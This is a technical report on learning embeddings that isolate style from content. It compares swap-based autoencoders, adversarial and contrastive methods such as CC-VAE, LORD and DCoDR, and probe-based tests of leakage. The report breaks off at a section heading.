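# Separating style from content in learned embeddings, and testing the separation

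## Style, content and what it means to isolate a factor

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained neural network assigns to an input such as an image, a sound clip or a paragraph. The distance or angle between two lists represents how similar the two inputs are. Most embeddings blend many kinds of similarity. Researchers have also tried to build embeddings in which closeness reflects only one chosen property.

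An embedding that isolates slant would place a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 close together if they lean to the right by the same amount. It would have to ignore which digit each one is, and with it most of what people notice first. It would also have to place the right-leaning 3 closer to the 7 than to a left-leaning 3. Likewise, an embedding that isolates orientation would have to place a van and a sports car close together when they are seen from the same angle, ignoring body shape, paint and background.

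A factor of variation is a property that differs from one input to the next, such as slant, stroke thickness, digit class, hue or viewing angle. Content here means whatever the class or identity label fixes, such as which digit or car an image shows, or what a text says. Style is what still varies among items with the same content, such as slant, pose, lighting or manner of writing. If a network represents content and style in separate parts of its output, those parts are called the content code and the style code.

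### The names change places

Many papers use "style" and "content" differently, and some reverse them. Gabbay and Hoshen (2019), in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, call a person's identity the "class" and call head pose and expression "content", although these are style in the sense above. They use "style" for the remaining factors, such as noise and background. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Content and Style*, define content as the factors that matter most for reconstructing the images in a dataset. Pose matters more than identity in face photographs, so they count pose as content and identity as style.

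Other definitions depend on how the data came about. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines content as what several collections of data share. If one collection holds men's faces and another holds women's, facial expression is content and the traits specific to each sex are style. *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Content and Style via Variance-Invariance Constraints* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the usage in this report, treating digit and musical pitch as content and ink colour and timbre as style. A "content" score in one paper may therefore measure what another paper defines as "style".

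Four image collections recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits, with the digit class as label and stroke width, slant and shape as unlabelled style.
- SmallNORB holds photographs of toys that vary in object type, lighting, elevation and azimuth (the horizontal viewing angle).
- Cars3D holds images of car models at varying azimuth and elevation.
- Shapes3D holds computer-drawn scenes of one solid object in a room, with exactly six factors: the hues of floor, wall and object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation.

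Even once the terms are defined, the choice of label determines which factors belong to which code. In one set-up on SmallNORB, Gabbay and Hoshen included object type, lighting and elevation in the class label, which left only azimuth for the other code. In a second set-up they removed elevation from the label, so the other code had to hold both elevation and azimuth.

### Two conditions, each trivial alone

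Murphy, Jampani and colleagues (2021), in *Learning ABCs*, describe isolation as a representation that is informative about some factors and not about others. Mutual information makes this exact. Write U for the embedding and G for a factor:

$$I(U;G)=\sum_{u,g}p(u,g)\,\log\frac{p(g\mid u)}{p(g)}$$

The mutual information I(U;G) is zero when the embedding U doesn't help to guess the factor G. It is highest when the embedding determines the factor. For ten equally common digits, that maximum is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. An embedding isolates slant if I(U;G) is high when G is slant and low when G is any other factor. Information about an unwanted factor is called leakage.

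Either condition is easy to meet alone. The raw image, used as its own embedding, meets the first because it retains every factor. A network that outputs the same numbers for every image meets the second, since it has no leakage, but its output carries no information about the image.

The second shortcut has misled researchers. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, revisited an experiment on networks that estimate a quantity from two noisy cues. Earlier work had frozen such a network, attached it to a larger one with a third cue, and taken the combination's optimal performance as evidence that the frozen part computed probabilities. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" that only passes its inputs through would perform equally well, so they also test whether the inputs can still be recovered.

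Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained simple classifiers on a finished speech embedding. One identified the speaker, out of 251, with 97.4% accuracy, and another identified the speech sound, out of 41, with 64.6% accuracy. This is a good result for a general-purpose embedding, but the embedding would fail as a representation of voice alone because it also reveals much of what the person said.

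The two demands correspond to sufficiency and minimality in information theory. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a representation as sufficient for a target if it keeps all the information the input had about the target, and minimal if it keeps as little information about the input as possible while remaining sufficient. Minimality is stricter than a check for leakage because it also rules out properties nobody thought to list, such as the texture of the paper.

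The second condition needs a correction when factors are correlated in the data. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) give the example of fruit. Bananas are mostly yellow, so even a perfect code for shape carries information about colour. Likewise, if the 7s in a collection lean more than the 3s, a perfect code for slant will predict the digit better than chance. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require that the code U reveal nothing more about the other factors G′ once the wanted factor G is known, written I(U;G′|G) = 0. The simpler test, I(U;G′) = 0, is fair only on crossed data, in which every style occurs with every content and neither predicts the other.

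Whether I(U;G) is low also depends on how small a difference between embeddings is counted. An ordinary network is deterministic and generally preserves all the information in its input, even if only in minute differences between outputs. Murphy and colleagues therefore add a fixed amount of noise to the embedding before estimating I(U;G), so that differences too small to matter don't count towards the estimate.

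### Isolating one factor and disentangling them all

Disentanglement is more ambitious than isolation. It gives each factor its own coordinate or block of coordinates, and together the blocks describe the whole input. Isolation lets the network discard everything but the isolated factor, and slant and thickness can share the same few coordinates.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties of a network that draws images from codes. A code for size is consistent if the drawn object never changes size while the code stays fixed. It is restrictive if changing that code alone changes nothing except size. Neither property implies the other, and Shu and colleagues prove that labels for one factor guarantee only consistency for that factor's code. With digit labels, for example, a fixed digit code always produces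 the same digit, but changing the code may also change the slant.

To see why this matters for style, suppose slant is either left or right, equally often in every digit class. A network could use style code A for right-leaning 0s to 4s and left-leaning 5s to 9s, and code B for the rest. It can redraw every image, because the digit and style codes together determine the slant. The style code leaks no information about the digit. Yet a 3 and a 7 with the same style code lean opposite ways, and if all ten digits are equally common, the style code alone carries no information about slant.

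In practice, networks rarely fail that badly. Across 864 models trained on Shapes3D, Shu and colleagues found that consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, even though training targeted only one or the other. They attribute the correlation to the models' built-in tendencies and suspect it led many researchers to believe labelling one factor was enough.

### The machinery

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a code, and a decoder is one that turns a code back into an input. An autoencoder combines the two and is trained to reproduce its input, which forces the code to hold the information required to reconstruct the input. Some methods split the code into two parts and train by swapping those parts between images.

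In a variational autoencoder, the encoder maps each input to a mean and a spread for every coordinate of the code, and the decoder works from a random draw from these distributions. Training adds a penalty that pulls the distributions towards a fixed one, usually the standard normal distribution, which discourages storing information in the code. Researchers usually take the mean as the embedding.

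Contrastive training needs no decoder. It presents pairs of inputs that ought to match and pushes each input's embedding towards its partner's and away from everyone else's. The usual loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced. For K pairs with embeddings uᵢ and uᵢ⁺, a similarity score s and a scale τ called the temperature, a common form is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(u_i,u_i^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(s(u_i,u_j^{+})/\tau\big)}$$

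The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner out of K candidates. If the network gives every input the same embedding, every fraction is 1/K and the loss is log K, which is no better than random guessing. The information the embedding keeps depends on what the partners share. Pairing 3s written by different people rewards keeping content, while pairing different digits with the same slant would reward keeping style.

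van den Oord and colleagues also showed that log K minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between partners, and people took to using InfoNCE as a measuring instrument. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that it is not a valid estimator. Their modified loss measures mutual information accurately, but the embeddings it trains do no better on later tasks. A low InfoNCE loss is thus weak evidence about how many bits an embedding holds.

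Nearest neighbours and probes are two common tools for examining a finished embedding. The nearest neighbour of a query is the item in a collection whose embedding lies closest to the query's. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a factor from embeddings while the network that made them stays frozen. Its accuracy depends partly on its own power. When van den Oord and colleagues gave their speech-sound classifier one hidden layer, its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 72.5% on the same embeddings.

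### What the training data must supply

If every digit image is labeled with its class and its measured slant, a network can learn to predict the slant. Such full labels are scarce, because people can easily name a car's model but few can state its three-dimensional orientation in degrees.

Class labels take much less work to collect. Gabbay and Hoshen note that tracking one person through a video yields many poses of the same identity. Set supervision, as Murphy and colleagues call it, needs only the grouping of examples into sets. Within each set, the inactive factors stay constant and the active ones vary. In a set of photographs of one car on a turntable, for example, the car is inactive and the angle is active.

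The wanted factor, angle, is hard to isolate because it is the active one, which varies within each set. Nothing in the data links a photograph of one car to a photograph of another car at the same angle. If each set held angle constant instead, InfoNCE could isolate it by pulling the set together, but somebody would have to photograph many different cars from exactly the same viewpoint. One response is to have the network search for the matches across sets itself.

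Matched pairs are a weaker form of supervision that can be easier to collect than labels. Shu and colleagues observe that it is easier to find pictures of different people in the same glasses than to define types of glasses. Data augmentation creates pairs by cropping or recolouring a single image. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove that under suitable conditions, training on such pairs recovers the part the two versions share, even when style depends on content. They call the shared part "content". The method discards style, which is the part of interest here.

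### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Without labels, groups or pairs, the data cannot determine which factors to separate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for any set of two or more independent factors.

For example, suppose slant and thickness are independent and follow the same bell curve. Every digit can also be described by two other numbers, slant plus thickness and slant minus thickness, which are also independent and, after rescaling, follow the same bell curve. Generating digits from the new pair would produce the same images equally often. A code with one coordinate for slant and one for thickness is disentangled under the first description but thoroughly mixed under the second, and no number of images is enough to choose between the descriptions. Isolating a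 single factor has the same problem, because nothing in the images identifies slant, rather than the sum, as the factor to keep.

The theorem does not rule out separating factors under added assumptions. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that real data may have structure that a suitably designed model can exploit. Wu and colleagues rely on one such regularity, that the digits in a handwritten phone number keep changing while the ink colour stays the same. Generic methods did less well. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the method. In a later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they attributed 37% of the variance to the choice of training objective and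 reported finding no way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) showed that pairs of images sharing some factors can in theory be enough to disentangle the factors of variation if one knows how many changed, even without knowing which ones. The paper's practical method estimates that number from the data, and it reliably learned disentangled codes on several benchmark datasets.

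Theorists have since looked for other assumptions that could replace pairs. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) allows factors to be statistically dependent but restricts how they act on the data. Its simplest version requires each factor to control separate pixels. This fits handwriting poorly, because slant and digit class affect the same pixels, though the paper also offers looser versions. For text, *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) proves that content and style are separated if they are independent and the training losses reach exactly zero. Few real collections of writing would meet the independence condition, since style tends to vary with content.

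Timilsina and colleagues drop the independence requirement and assume only that each image is labeled with its collection. Matching the overall distributions of the collections is not enough to separate style from content, so they also require that a small change in style move the image at right angles to any small change in content. According to their theory, the content can still be recovered when this condition holds only approximately, but the style code then contains some information about the content.

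## Splitting the code in two and swapping the parts

With nothing more than class labels, an autoencoder can learn to put content and style in separate codes. Take two handwritten 3s, x₁ and x₁′. The encoder computes a content code c and a style code z for each. The decoder then receives the style code of x₁ with the content code of x₁′, and training penalises any difference between its output and x₁:

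$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}=\big\|x_1-\mathrm{Dec}\big(z(x_1),\,c(x_1')\big)\big\|^2$$

Since both images show a 3, swapping their content codes should change nothing. The slant of x₁ has to come from its own style code, because the other 3 may slant differently. The loss therefore pushes information about style into the style code.

The loss does not keep content out of the style code. The encoder can put a full description of the image in the style code, the decoder can ignore the content code, and the loss still falls to zero. Given the style code of a 3 and the content code of a 7, such a decoder draws the original 3 again. Szabó, Hu and colleagues call this the shortcut problem in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017).

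One remedy is to make the style code too small to hold the full description. Szabó and colleagues tried style codes of 2, 16 and 128 numbers on computer-drawn cars, and the swapped images got worse as the code grew. Finding the right size takes trial and error. Even a small code doesn't strictly limit the information it holds, because one continuous number can in principle store an unlimited amount, as Gabbay and Hoshen point out.

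### Scoring the swapped image

A swap between different digits would expose the shortcut, but the training data contain no picture of the right answer, such as this 7 with the slant of that 3. Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, replaced the missing picture with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Each training step uses two images of one class, x₁ and x₁′, and a third, x₂, from another class:

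1. The decoder redraws x₁ from its style code, once with its own content code and once with that of x₁′. Training compares both results with x₁.
2. The decoder combines the style code of x₁ with the content code of x₂. The discriminator receives the result together with the class label of x₂, and estimates the probability that it is a real image of that class. The encoder and decoder adjust to raise this estimate.
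3. The decoder does the same with a random style code in place of the one from x₁.
4. The discriminator takes its own turn, learning to accept the real x₂ and reject the swapped image.

The loss for the encoder and decoder has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x_1\mid z_1,c)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x_1)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second is the variational autoencoder's penalty on information in the style code, called the KL penalty. The third, with weight λ, is high when the discriminator rejects the swapped images. A decoder that takes the shortcut makes the third term high, because it draws a 3 when the swapped image should be a 7.

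Mathieu and colleagues checked for leakage by training a two-layer probe to predict identity from each code. With the style code, the probe's error rate was close to that of guessing: 79.9% against 80.0% on NORB (toy photographs), 59.8% against 60.7% on Sprites (video-game characters), and 96.4% for both on a set of faces. With the content code, its error rates on the same datasets were 13.5%, 5.2% and 0.08%.

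The NORB result is weaker than it looks. The model was trained on the identities of 25 individual toys, but the probe tested only for five broader categories, such as truck or airplane. A style code could contain information that distinguishes one truck from another and still pass this test.

### Leakage that the decoder ignores

Two years later, the same method did much worse on handwritten digits. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation with Cycle-Consistent Variational Auto-Encoders*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2018) trained probes to identify the digit from the method's style codes. The probes were 67% accurate when the code had 16 numbers and 72% accurate when it had 64, compared with about 10% for guessing. For the adversarial method of Szabó and colleagues, the figures were 96% and 98%, even though its swapped images looked convincing.

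Jha and colleagues suggest that this happens because the discriminator receives only finished images, so training can satisfy it by making the decoder ignore the digit information in the style code. The encoder then gets little training pressure to remove that information. The leftover information may not matter for image editing, but it makes the style code unsuitable as an embedding of style alone.

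Their own method, the cycle-consistent variational autoencoder (CC-VAE), puts the pressure on the encoder. It alternates between two cycles. The forward cycle is the same-class swap described above, with a KL penalty on the style code. The reverse cycle starts from a random style code z* and combines it with the content codes of any two images. The encoder then computes a style code for each of the two generated images, and training penalises the difference:

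$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}}=\big\|\,z\big(\mathrm{Dec}(z^*,c(x_1))\big)-z\big(\mathrm{Dec}(z^*,c(x_2))\big)\big\|_1$$

Suppose the decoder has generated a 3 and a 7 from the same z*. If the encoder's style code still depends on the digit, the two images get different style codes and the loss rises. This step updates only the encoder's weights, so changes to the decoder can't lower the loss.

The reverse cycle alone doesn't rule out the full shortcut. A decoder that ignored the content code would produce the same image twice, and the two style codes would match perfectly. The KL penalty discourages the shortcut because it penalizes information in the style code but not in the content code.

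In tests by Jha and colleagues, CC-VAE cut the accuracy of predicting the digit from the style code to 18% when the code had 16 numbers and 27% when it had 64. The content code still predicted the digit with 98% accuracy. CC-VAE did less well on LineMod, a set of computer-drawn views of 15 household objects and toys. A probe identified the object from the style code 57% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. The method of Mathieu and colleagues did worse, with the probe identifying the object 86% to 89% of the time.

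Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Open-Ended Content-Style Recombination via Leakage Filtering*, instead explicitly trained the decoder to ignore leaked information. They first trained a content encoder on class labels and froze it, then trained a style encoder and a decoder with two constraints. When the decoder combines the content code of one image of a 3 with the style code of another, it must reproduce the second image. When it combines the content code of a 3 with the style code of a 7, the frozen content encoder must place the result close to the 3 and far from the 7.

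The method succeeded at its purpose, which was to make extra training images. A classifier trained from scratch on five photographs of each of 497 new people named 8.7% of test faces correctly, and adding generated variations raised this to 27.2%. On digits, Ridgeway and Mozer also tried an adversarial penalty that removes content from the style code. A classifier trained on the resulting images recognised real digits less well than one trained on images from leakage filtering. These results are not evidence that the style code is free of content.

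Whether a code contains the class is therefore a separate question from whether the decoder uses it, and *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) tests both. In one configuration on MNIST, the decoder took the class almost entirely from the style code. When the two codes came from different digits, a classifier assigned 96.5% of the generated images to the digit that had supplied the style code. The paper also gradually blended the style code of a same-class donor into that of a donor from another class, and the digit in the image changed about 38% of the way through.

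### One content code for a whole group

Pose can also leak into the content code, because the swap loss takes that code from a single photograph, which has its own pose. *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder* (Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin, 2017) reduces this leakage by computing one content code from a group of images. The method, ML-VAE, requires labels for which images belong together, but not for what they show.

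For each image i, the encoder produces a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for every coordinate of the content code. ML-VAE multiplies the corresponding normal distributions, which gives another normal distribution for the group:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_G^2}=\sum_{i\in G}\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \mu_G=\sigma_G^2\sum_{i\in G}\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

This average gives more weight to estimates with lower variance. If a clear 7 gives mean 1 with variance 0.5 and a smudged 7 gives mean 2 with variance 2, the group's mean is 1.2 and its variance is 0.4. The group's variance is lower than either image's, and each added image lowers it further.

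The decoder redraws each image from the group's content code and the image's own style code. The KL penalty applies once to the group's content code and once to every style code. Storing the digit in the content code therefore adds to the penalty once per group, while storing it in the style codes adds to it once per image. This discourages the shortcut without a discriminator.

Bouchacourt and colleagues tested ML-VAE on MNIST and on celebrity photographs (48,880 people for training and 25,000 others for testing), and reported that the style code stayed uninformative about the class. When they combined the estimates using a mixture of the distributions instead of a product, identity seemed to enter the style code, and facial features changed along with the style.

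Gabbay and Hoshen object that a training batch has room for only a few images of each class, so the average still carries some of their poses. Their method, LORD, does away with averaging. It gives every car model one content vector and every photograph one style vector, fills them all with random numbers, and adjusts the numbers directly during training, along with the decoder's weights. There is no encoder at this stage. Write c_y for the content vector of car y, zᵢ for the style vector of image i, and εᵢ for random noise. The loss is

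$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i}\big\|\mathrm{Dec}(c_{y_i},\,z_i+\varepsilon_i)-x_i\big\|+\lambda\|z_i\|^2,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where the first term compares images by the features that a pretrained vision network computes from them. All photographs of a car share exactly the same content vector, so it can't record the pose of any one of them. The noise limits what the style vector can hold, and the penalty on its length stops the network from drowning out the noise with very large numbers.

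In a variational autoencoder, the network learns how much noise to add to each coordinate. When Gabbay and Hoshen used the KL penalty on SmallNORB, 126 of the 128 coordinates of the style code became pure noise. The other two had large means and hardly any noise, so they could still carry a small amount of information very clearly. LORD instead adds noise of the same strength to every coordinate throughout training.

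A new photograph has no learned vectors, so a second stage trains two encoders to predict them from images. Fitting vectors directly to each new image instead works badly, because a content vector fitted to a single photograph also encodes the pose.

### Comparing leakage in both directions

Gabbay and Hoshen compared LORD with four earlier methods, including DrNet, from *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations from Video* (2017). DrNet splits video frames into content and pose. It pulls the content codes of matching frames together and uses a discriminator to predict whether two pose codes belong to the same class.

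The table gives the accuracy of probes that predict, from each code, the factor it should not contain. On Cars3D, the factors are the car model and its pose, which combines one of 24 horizontal angles with one of four elevations. On SmallNORB, pose is the horizontal angle alone.

| Method | Cars3D: class from pose code | Cars3D: pose from class code | SmallNORB: class from pose code | SmallNORB: pose from class code |
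|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| ML-VAE | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| DrNet | 0.26 | 0.68 | under 0.01 | 0.78 |
| CC-VAE | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LORD | under 0.01 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Chance | under 0.01 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.05 |

The class codes of CC-VAE and DrNet reveal most of the pose, although their pose codes do fairly well at hiding class. For LORD, predictions of class from the pose code and of pose from the class code are both at chance. Gabbay and Hoshen report that all methods predicted class from the class code and pose from the pose code very accurately, but they give no figures for these predictions.

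They also tested variants of LORD on Cars3D to see which component kept the car model out of the pose code. With ordinary encoders in place of learned vectors and a KL penalty in place of fixed noise, a probe read the car model from the pose code with an accuracy of 0.95. With encoders and fixed noise, the accuracy was 0.92. Sharing one learned vector per car while keeping an encoder for pose gave 0.93 with the KL penalty and 0.22 with fixed noise. Using learned vectors for both codes, with no noise or length penalty, gave 0.10. Much of LORD's success thus comes from learning the vectors directly.

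A likely reason is the starting point. An encoder with random weights already produces codes that depend on the car, so training has to remove that dependence, while random vectors start with no information about the car. Training with random vectors takes about twice as many iterations.

The training loss doesn't show the difference in leakage. On Cars3D, the version with a pose encoder and fixed noise reached a slightly lower loss than LORD but leaked far more, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would have meant choosing the worse embedding.

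### Each car with its own zero

A style code can be free of leakage and still fail to isolate style. Suppose a network records the angle of every sedan correctly but adds 90° to the angle of every van. The decoder can identify the vehicle type from the content code, so it can subtract the 90° for vans and reconstruct every image perfectly. If the photographs of each type cover all angles equally, the style code has the same distribution for sedans and vans, and a probe can't predict the vehicle type from it. But if we combine the style code of a sedan at 30° with the content code of a van, the decoder subtracts 90° and draws the van at −60° instead of 30°.

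Szabó and colleagues call this the reference ambiguity. They prove that it can arise whenever at least two values of the style factor are equally likely, even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of which images share their content. In their example, the code mirrors the angle for one of two car types, swapping left and right. The left-leaning and right-leaning digits in the previous section are a case with only two style values.

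None of the losses described so far detects the error. Swaps between two vans work because both use the same zero. A discriminator receives an image of a realistic van at a plausible angle. The reverse cycle of CC-VAE recovers the same style code from the sedan and the van, as it should. In LORD, rotating all the style vectors of one car doesn't change their lengths or the noise distribution, so a decoder that reverses the rotation gets the same loss. But a nearest-neighbour search in such an embedding would match sedans with vans that face another way.

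Catching the error requires a real image of the correct result. Cars3D and SmallNORB have pose labels, so Gabbay and Hoshen could compare each swapped image with a real image of the target object in the intended pose. On Cars3D, the perceptual difference between the two was 0.078 for LORD, 0.095 for DrNet, 0.132 for ML-VAE and 0.141 for CC-VAE. This test barely detects leakage, though. The variant of LORD whose pose code could be used to identify the car with 0.95 accuracy scored 0.094, about the same as DrNet.

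In practice, the ambiguity often doesn't appear. Szabó and colleagues trained on about 3,000 car models at 24 angles and found that the angle always transferred correctly when the background was white. With random photographs as backgrounds, most cars still came out at the right angle, but some did not. They suggest that the greater complexity of the images caused the errors. Networks seem to learn the same zero angle for every car when the images are simple, but nothing in the training guarantees it.

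Some datasets have no reference orientation shared across objects. In LineMod, a toy duck and a toy cat seen from the same nominal viewpoint don't face the same way, so when Jha and colleagues swapped style codes between these objects, the viewpoint did not transfer.

### Replacing class labels with an assumption

V3 (Wu and colleagues, ICLR 2025) uses no class labels. It assumes that any training example made up of a sequence of fragments follows the pattern of the phone numbers mentioned earlier, in which the digits change while the ink stays the same. It also assumes the reverse between sequences, as when the ink changes from one phone number to the next but the same ten digits recur.

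An encoder gives each fragment a style code and a content code, and V3 replaces the content code with the nearest entry in a short learned list. It then measures how much each code varies, using the average distance between pairs. Let C_in and S_in be the variation of content and style codes within a sequence. Let C_out and S_out be the variation between sequences, after averaging the codes in each. Training asks for four inequalities:

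$$C_{\text{in}}\gg C_{\text{out}},\quad S_{\text{out}}\gg S_{\text{in}},\quad C_{\text{in}}\gg S_{\text{in}},\quad S_{\text{out}}\gg C_{\text{out}}$$

Each one becomes a penalty such as max(0, 1 − S_out/(r·S_in)), which is zero when S_out is at least r times S_in. Wu and colleagues set r between 5 and 15.

In the terms of set supervision, a phone number is a set in which style is the inactive factor. This works against the reference ambiguity because a 3 and a 7 in the same number must receive nearly the same style code, so the network can't easily use a different zero point for style for each digit.

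On 100,000 artificial phone numbers in eight ink colours, V3 performed nearly as well as methods trained with labels. Wu and colleagues ranked digits by the similarity of their style codes and scored the rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, out of 100. Style codes scored 95.4 for finding the same ink and 12.8 for finding the same digit, for which a random ranking would score about 10. A model trained on labels for both factors scored 96.2 for ink. Content codes scored 83.2 for digits and 14.9 for ink.

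Real data fit the assumption less well. On photographs of house numbers, a linear probe read the digit from V3's content code with 40.6% accuracy, against 97.0% for a model trained on digit labels. More than half of these numbers have only two digits, which leaves little variation within a sequence. On recorded speech, a probe identified the speech sound with 52.1% accuracy from the content code and 40.4% from the style code, so the style code held much of the information about what was said as well as the voice. Someone must also cut the input into fragments before V3 can use it.

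How useful each of the four penalties is depends on the dataset. On musical notes, dropping the first lowered the score for finding the same pitch from 89.9 to 19.2. On phone numbers, dropping the third raised the score for digits from 83.2 to 96.3. Wu and colleagues keep all four because it is hard to know beforehand which one could be dropped for a new dataset.

Other recent methods still rely on labels or matched examples. *VQ-Style* (2026) swaps codes between motion clips with style labels. The labels help organise the style code, but style can still leak into the content code, so the method adds a penalty on the mutual information between content codes and style labels. *SCFlow* (2025) trains on triplets of images, in which one supplies the content, another supplies the style, and a third combines the two. The network learns to merge the first two into the third, using embeddings from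 an existing vision model instead of pixels. It is given no definition of style or content and learns the distinction from the triplets.

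## Training the style code to ignore the class label

Class labels can do more than determine which images to swap. They also allow a loss to act directly on the style code, by requiring its distribution to be the same in every class. With z for the style code and y for the class, the aim is

$$q(z\mid y=k)=q(z)\quad\text{for every class }k,$$

which holds exactly when I(z;y) = 0.

Giving the decoder the class label doesn't guarantee that the style code will exclude class information. In *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015), the decoder of one MNIST model receives the digit's label along with a style code of 15 numbers, so the style code doesn't need to encode which digit it is. But a flexible network can still ignore the label and store the whole image in the style code, as Yasutomi and Tanaka (2023) point out in *Style Feature Extraction Using Contrastive Conditioned Variational Autoencoders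 with Mutual Information Constraints*. Researchers have therefore added losses that discourage the style code from containing class information.

### Negatives from the same class

In contrastive training, a network learns embeddings that distinguish each input's partner from other inputs, called negatives. Recording the digit in the embedding of a 3 helps if the negatives include 4s and 7s, but not if they are all 3s. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) explains that a network can't use an attribute to separate partners from negatives when all of them share it.

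An embedding can retain an attribute even when the training loss gives it no reason to. Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, trained speech embeddings with positives from the same recording and negatives from other recordings of the same speaker. A linear probe could still identify the speaker, out of 251, with about 71% accuracy, compared with 93.4% when the negatives were ordinary ones. Accuracy on speech sounds rose slightly, from 63.6% to 64.3%. One likely reason speaker information remains is that the loss compares the outputs of a small network placed after the embedding, and that network can discard the information while the embedding keeps it.

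Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *A Contrastive Objective for Learning Disentangled Representations*, apply the idea to the style code itself. Their method, DCoDR, includes a loss that pushes apart the codes of images in the same class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(x)=\log\sum_{x':\,y'=y}\exp\big(s(z(x'),z(x))\big)$$

Here s is cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of a code, so each code can be treated as a point on a sphere. The loss is lowest when the codes of each class spread evenly over the whole sphere, and higher when they cluster in one region. If the 3s and the 7s both spread evenly, their codes have the same distribution and no probe can distinguish them.

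This loss has an easy shortcut. It rewards an even spread but doesn't determine which image goes where, so a network could spread out the 3s according to specks in the background and ignore slant altogether. Kahana and Hoshen counter this feature suppression, as researchers call it, in two ways. A decoder has to redraw each image from its class label and style code, so the code must hold what the label leaves out. A second loss pulls together the codes of two altered copies of the same image, A₁(x) and A₂(x):

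$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}(x)=-s\big(z(A_1(x)),\,z(A_2(x))\big)$$

The alterations are crops, blurring, and increases in contrast and saturation. Background specks that blurring removes can no longer determine the code. Kahana and Hoshen also initialize the encoder with weights from a network trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs.

The table shows what each part contributes on SmallNORB. It lists the accuracy of probes that predict the object from the style code, and the average accuracy for the other factors. The code should reveal the other factors but not the object.

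| Training | Object from style code | Other factors from style code |
|---|---|---|
| Same-class negatives only | 0.021 | 0.166 |
| With reconstruction | 0.057 | 0.555 |
| With altered copies | 0.071 | 0.730 |
| With both | 0.143 | 0.785 |
| Both, negatives from all classes | 0.863 | 0.829 |
| Both, no pretrained weights | 0.253 | 0.701 |
| Both, a standard set of alterations | 0.244 | 0.643 |
| Ideal | 0.020 | 1 |

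When the style code is trained with only same-class negatives, it contains almost no information about the object and little about anything else. Adding reconstruction and altered copies to the training restores most of the wanted information, but also lets in some information about the object. Replacing the same-class negatives with ordinary ones brings back nearly all the information about the object.

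The choice of alterations matters because the code learns to ignore whatever they change. On Cars3D, a version without reconstruction reached an average accuracy of 0.960 for the wanted factors with blurring, but only 0.725 with horizontal flipping. Flipping reverses the direction a car faces, so treating the two images as equivalent removes some information about orientation from the code. Standard contrastive methods use alterations that preserve the class and change much of the rest, which suits a content code better than a style code.

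These experiments also show that LORD's style code can leak the class, although leakage was at chance in Gabbay and Hoshen's tests. Their SmallNORB labels fixed the lighting as well as the object. When Kahana and Hoshen used labels for the object alone, a probe identified the object from LORD's style code 39.3% of the time. On Shapes3D, a probe identified the class 70.3% of the time from LORD's code and 24.5% of the time from DCoDR's, compared with about 25% for guessing.

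DCoDR has trouble when classes are small, because an even spread is hard to estimate from a few images. On celebrity photographs, where each person is a class with only a few images, the style code predicted the positions of facial landmarks with an average error of 1.127 without a decoder and 0.858 with one. LORD's error was 0.862. Adding the decoder increased training time on Cars3D from 1.5 to 5.5 hours, compared with 7.5 hours for LORD. The method also requires a discrete class label, so it can't directly remove a continuous factor.

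Same-class negatives do not prevent the reference ambiguity, in which each car type has its own zero angle. As with LORD, the decoder can undo a rotation of all the van codes, and the rotation leaves the similarities between vans unchanged. Any other loss that depends only on the distribution of codes within each class also fails to prevent this ambiguity. Kahana and Hoshen acknowledge that nothing guarantees that codes align across classes, but report that they often align well in practice. They suspect that decoders encourage alignment because separate conventions for each class are harder to learn.

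### Reversing the gradient of a class predictor

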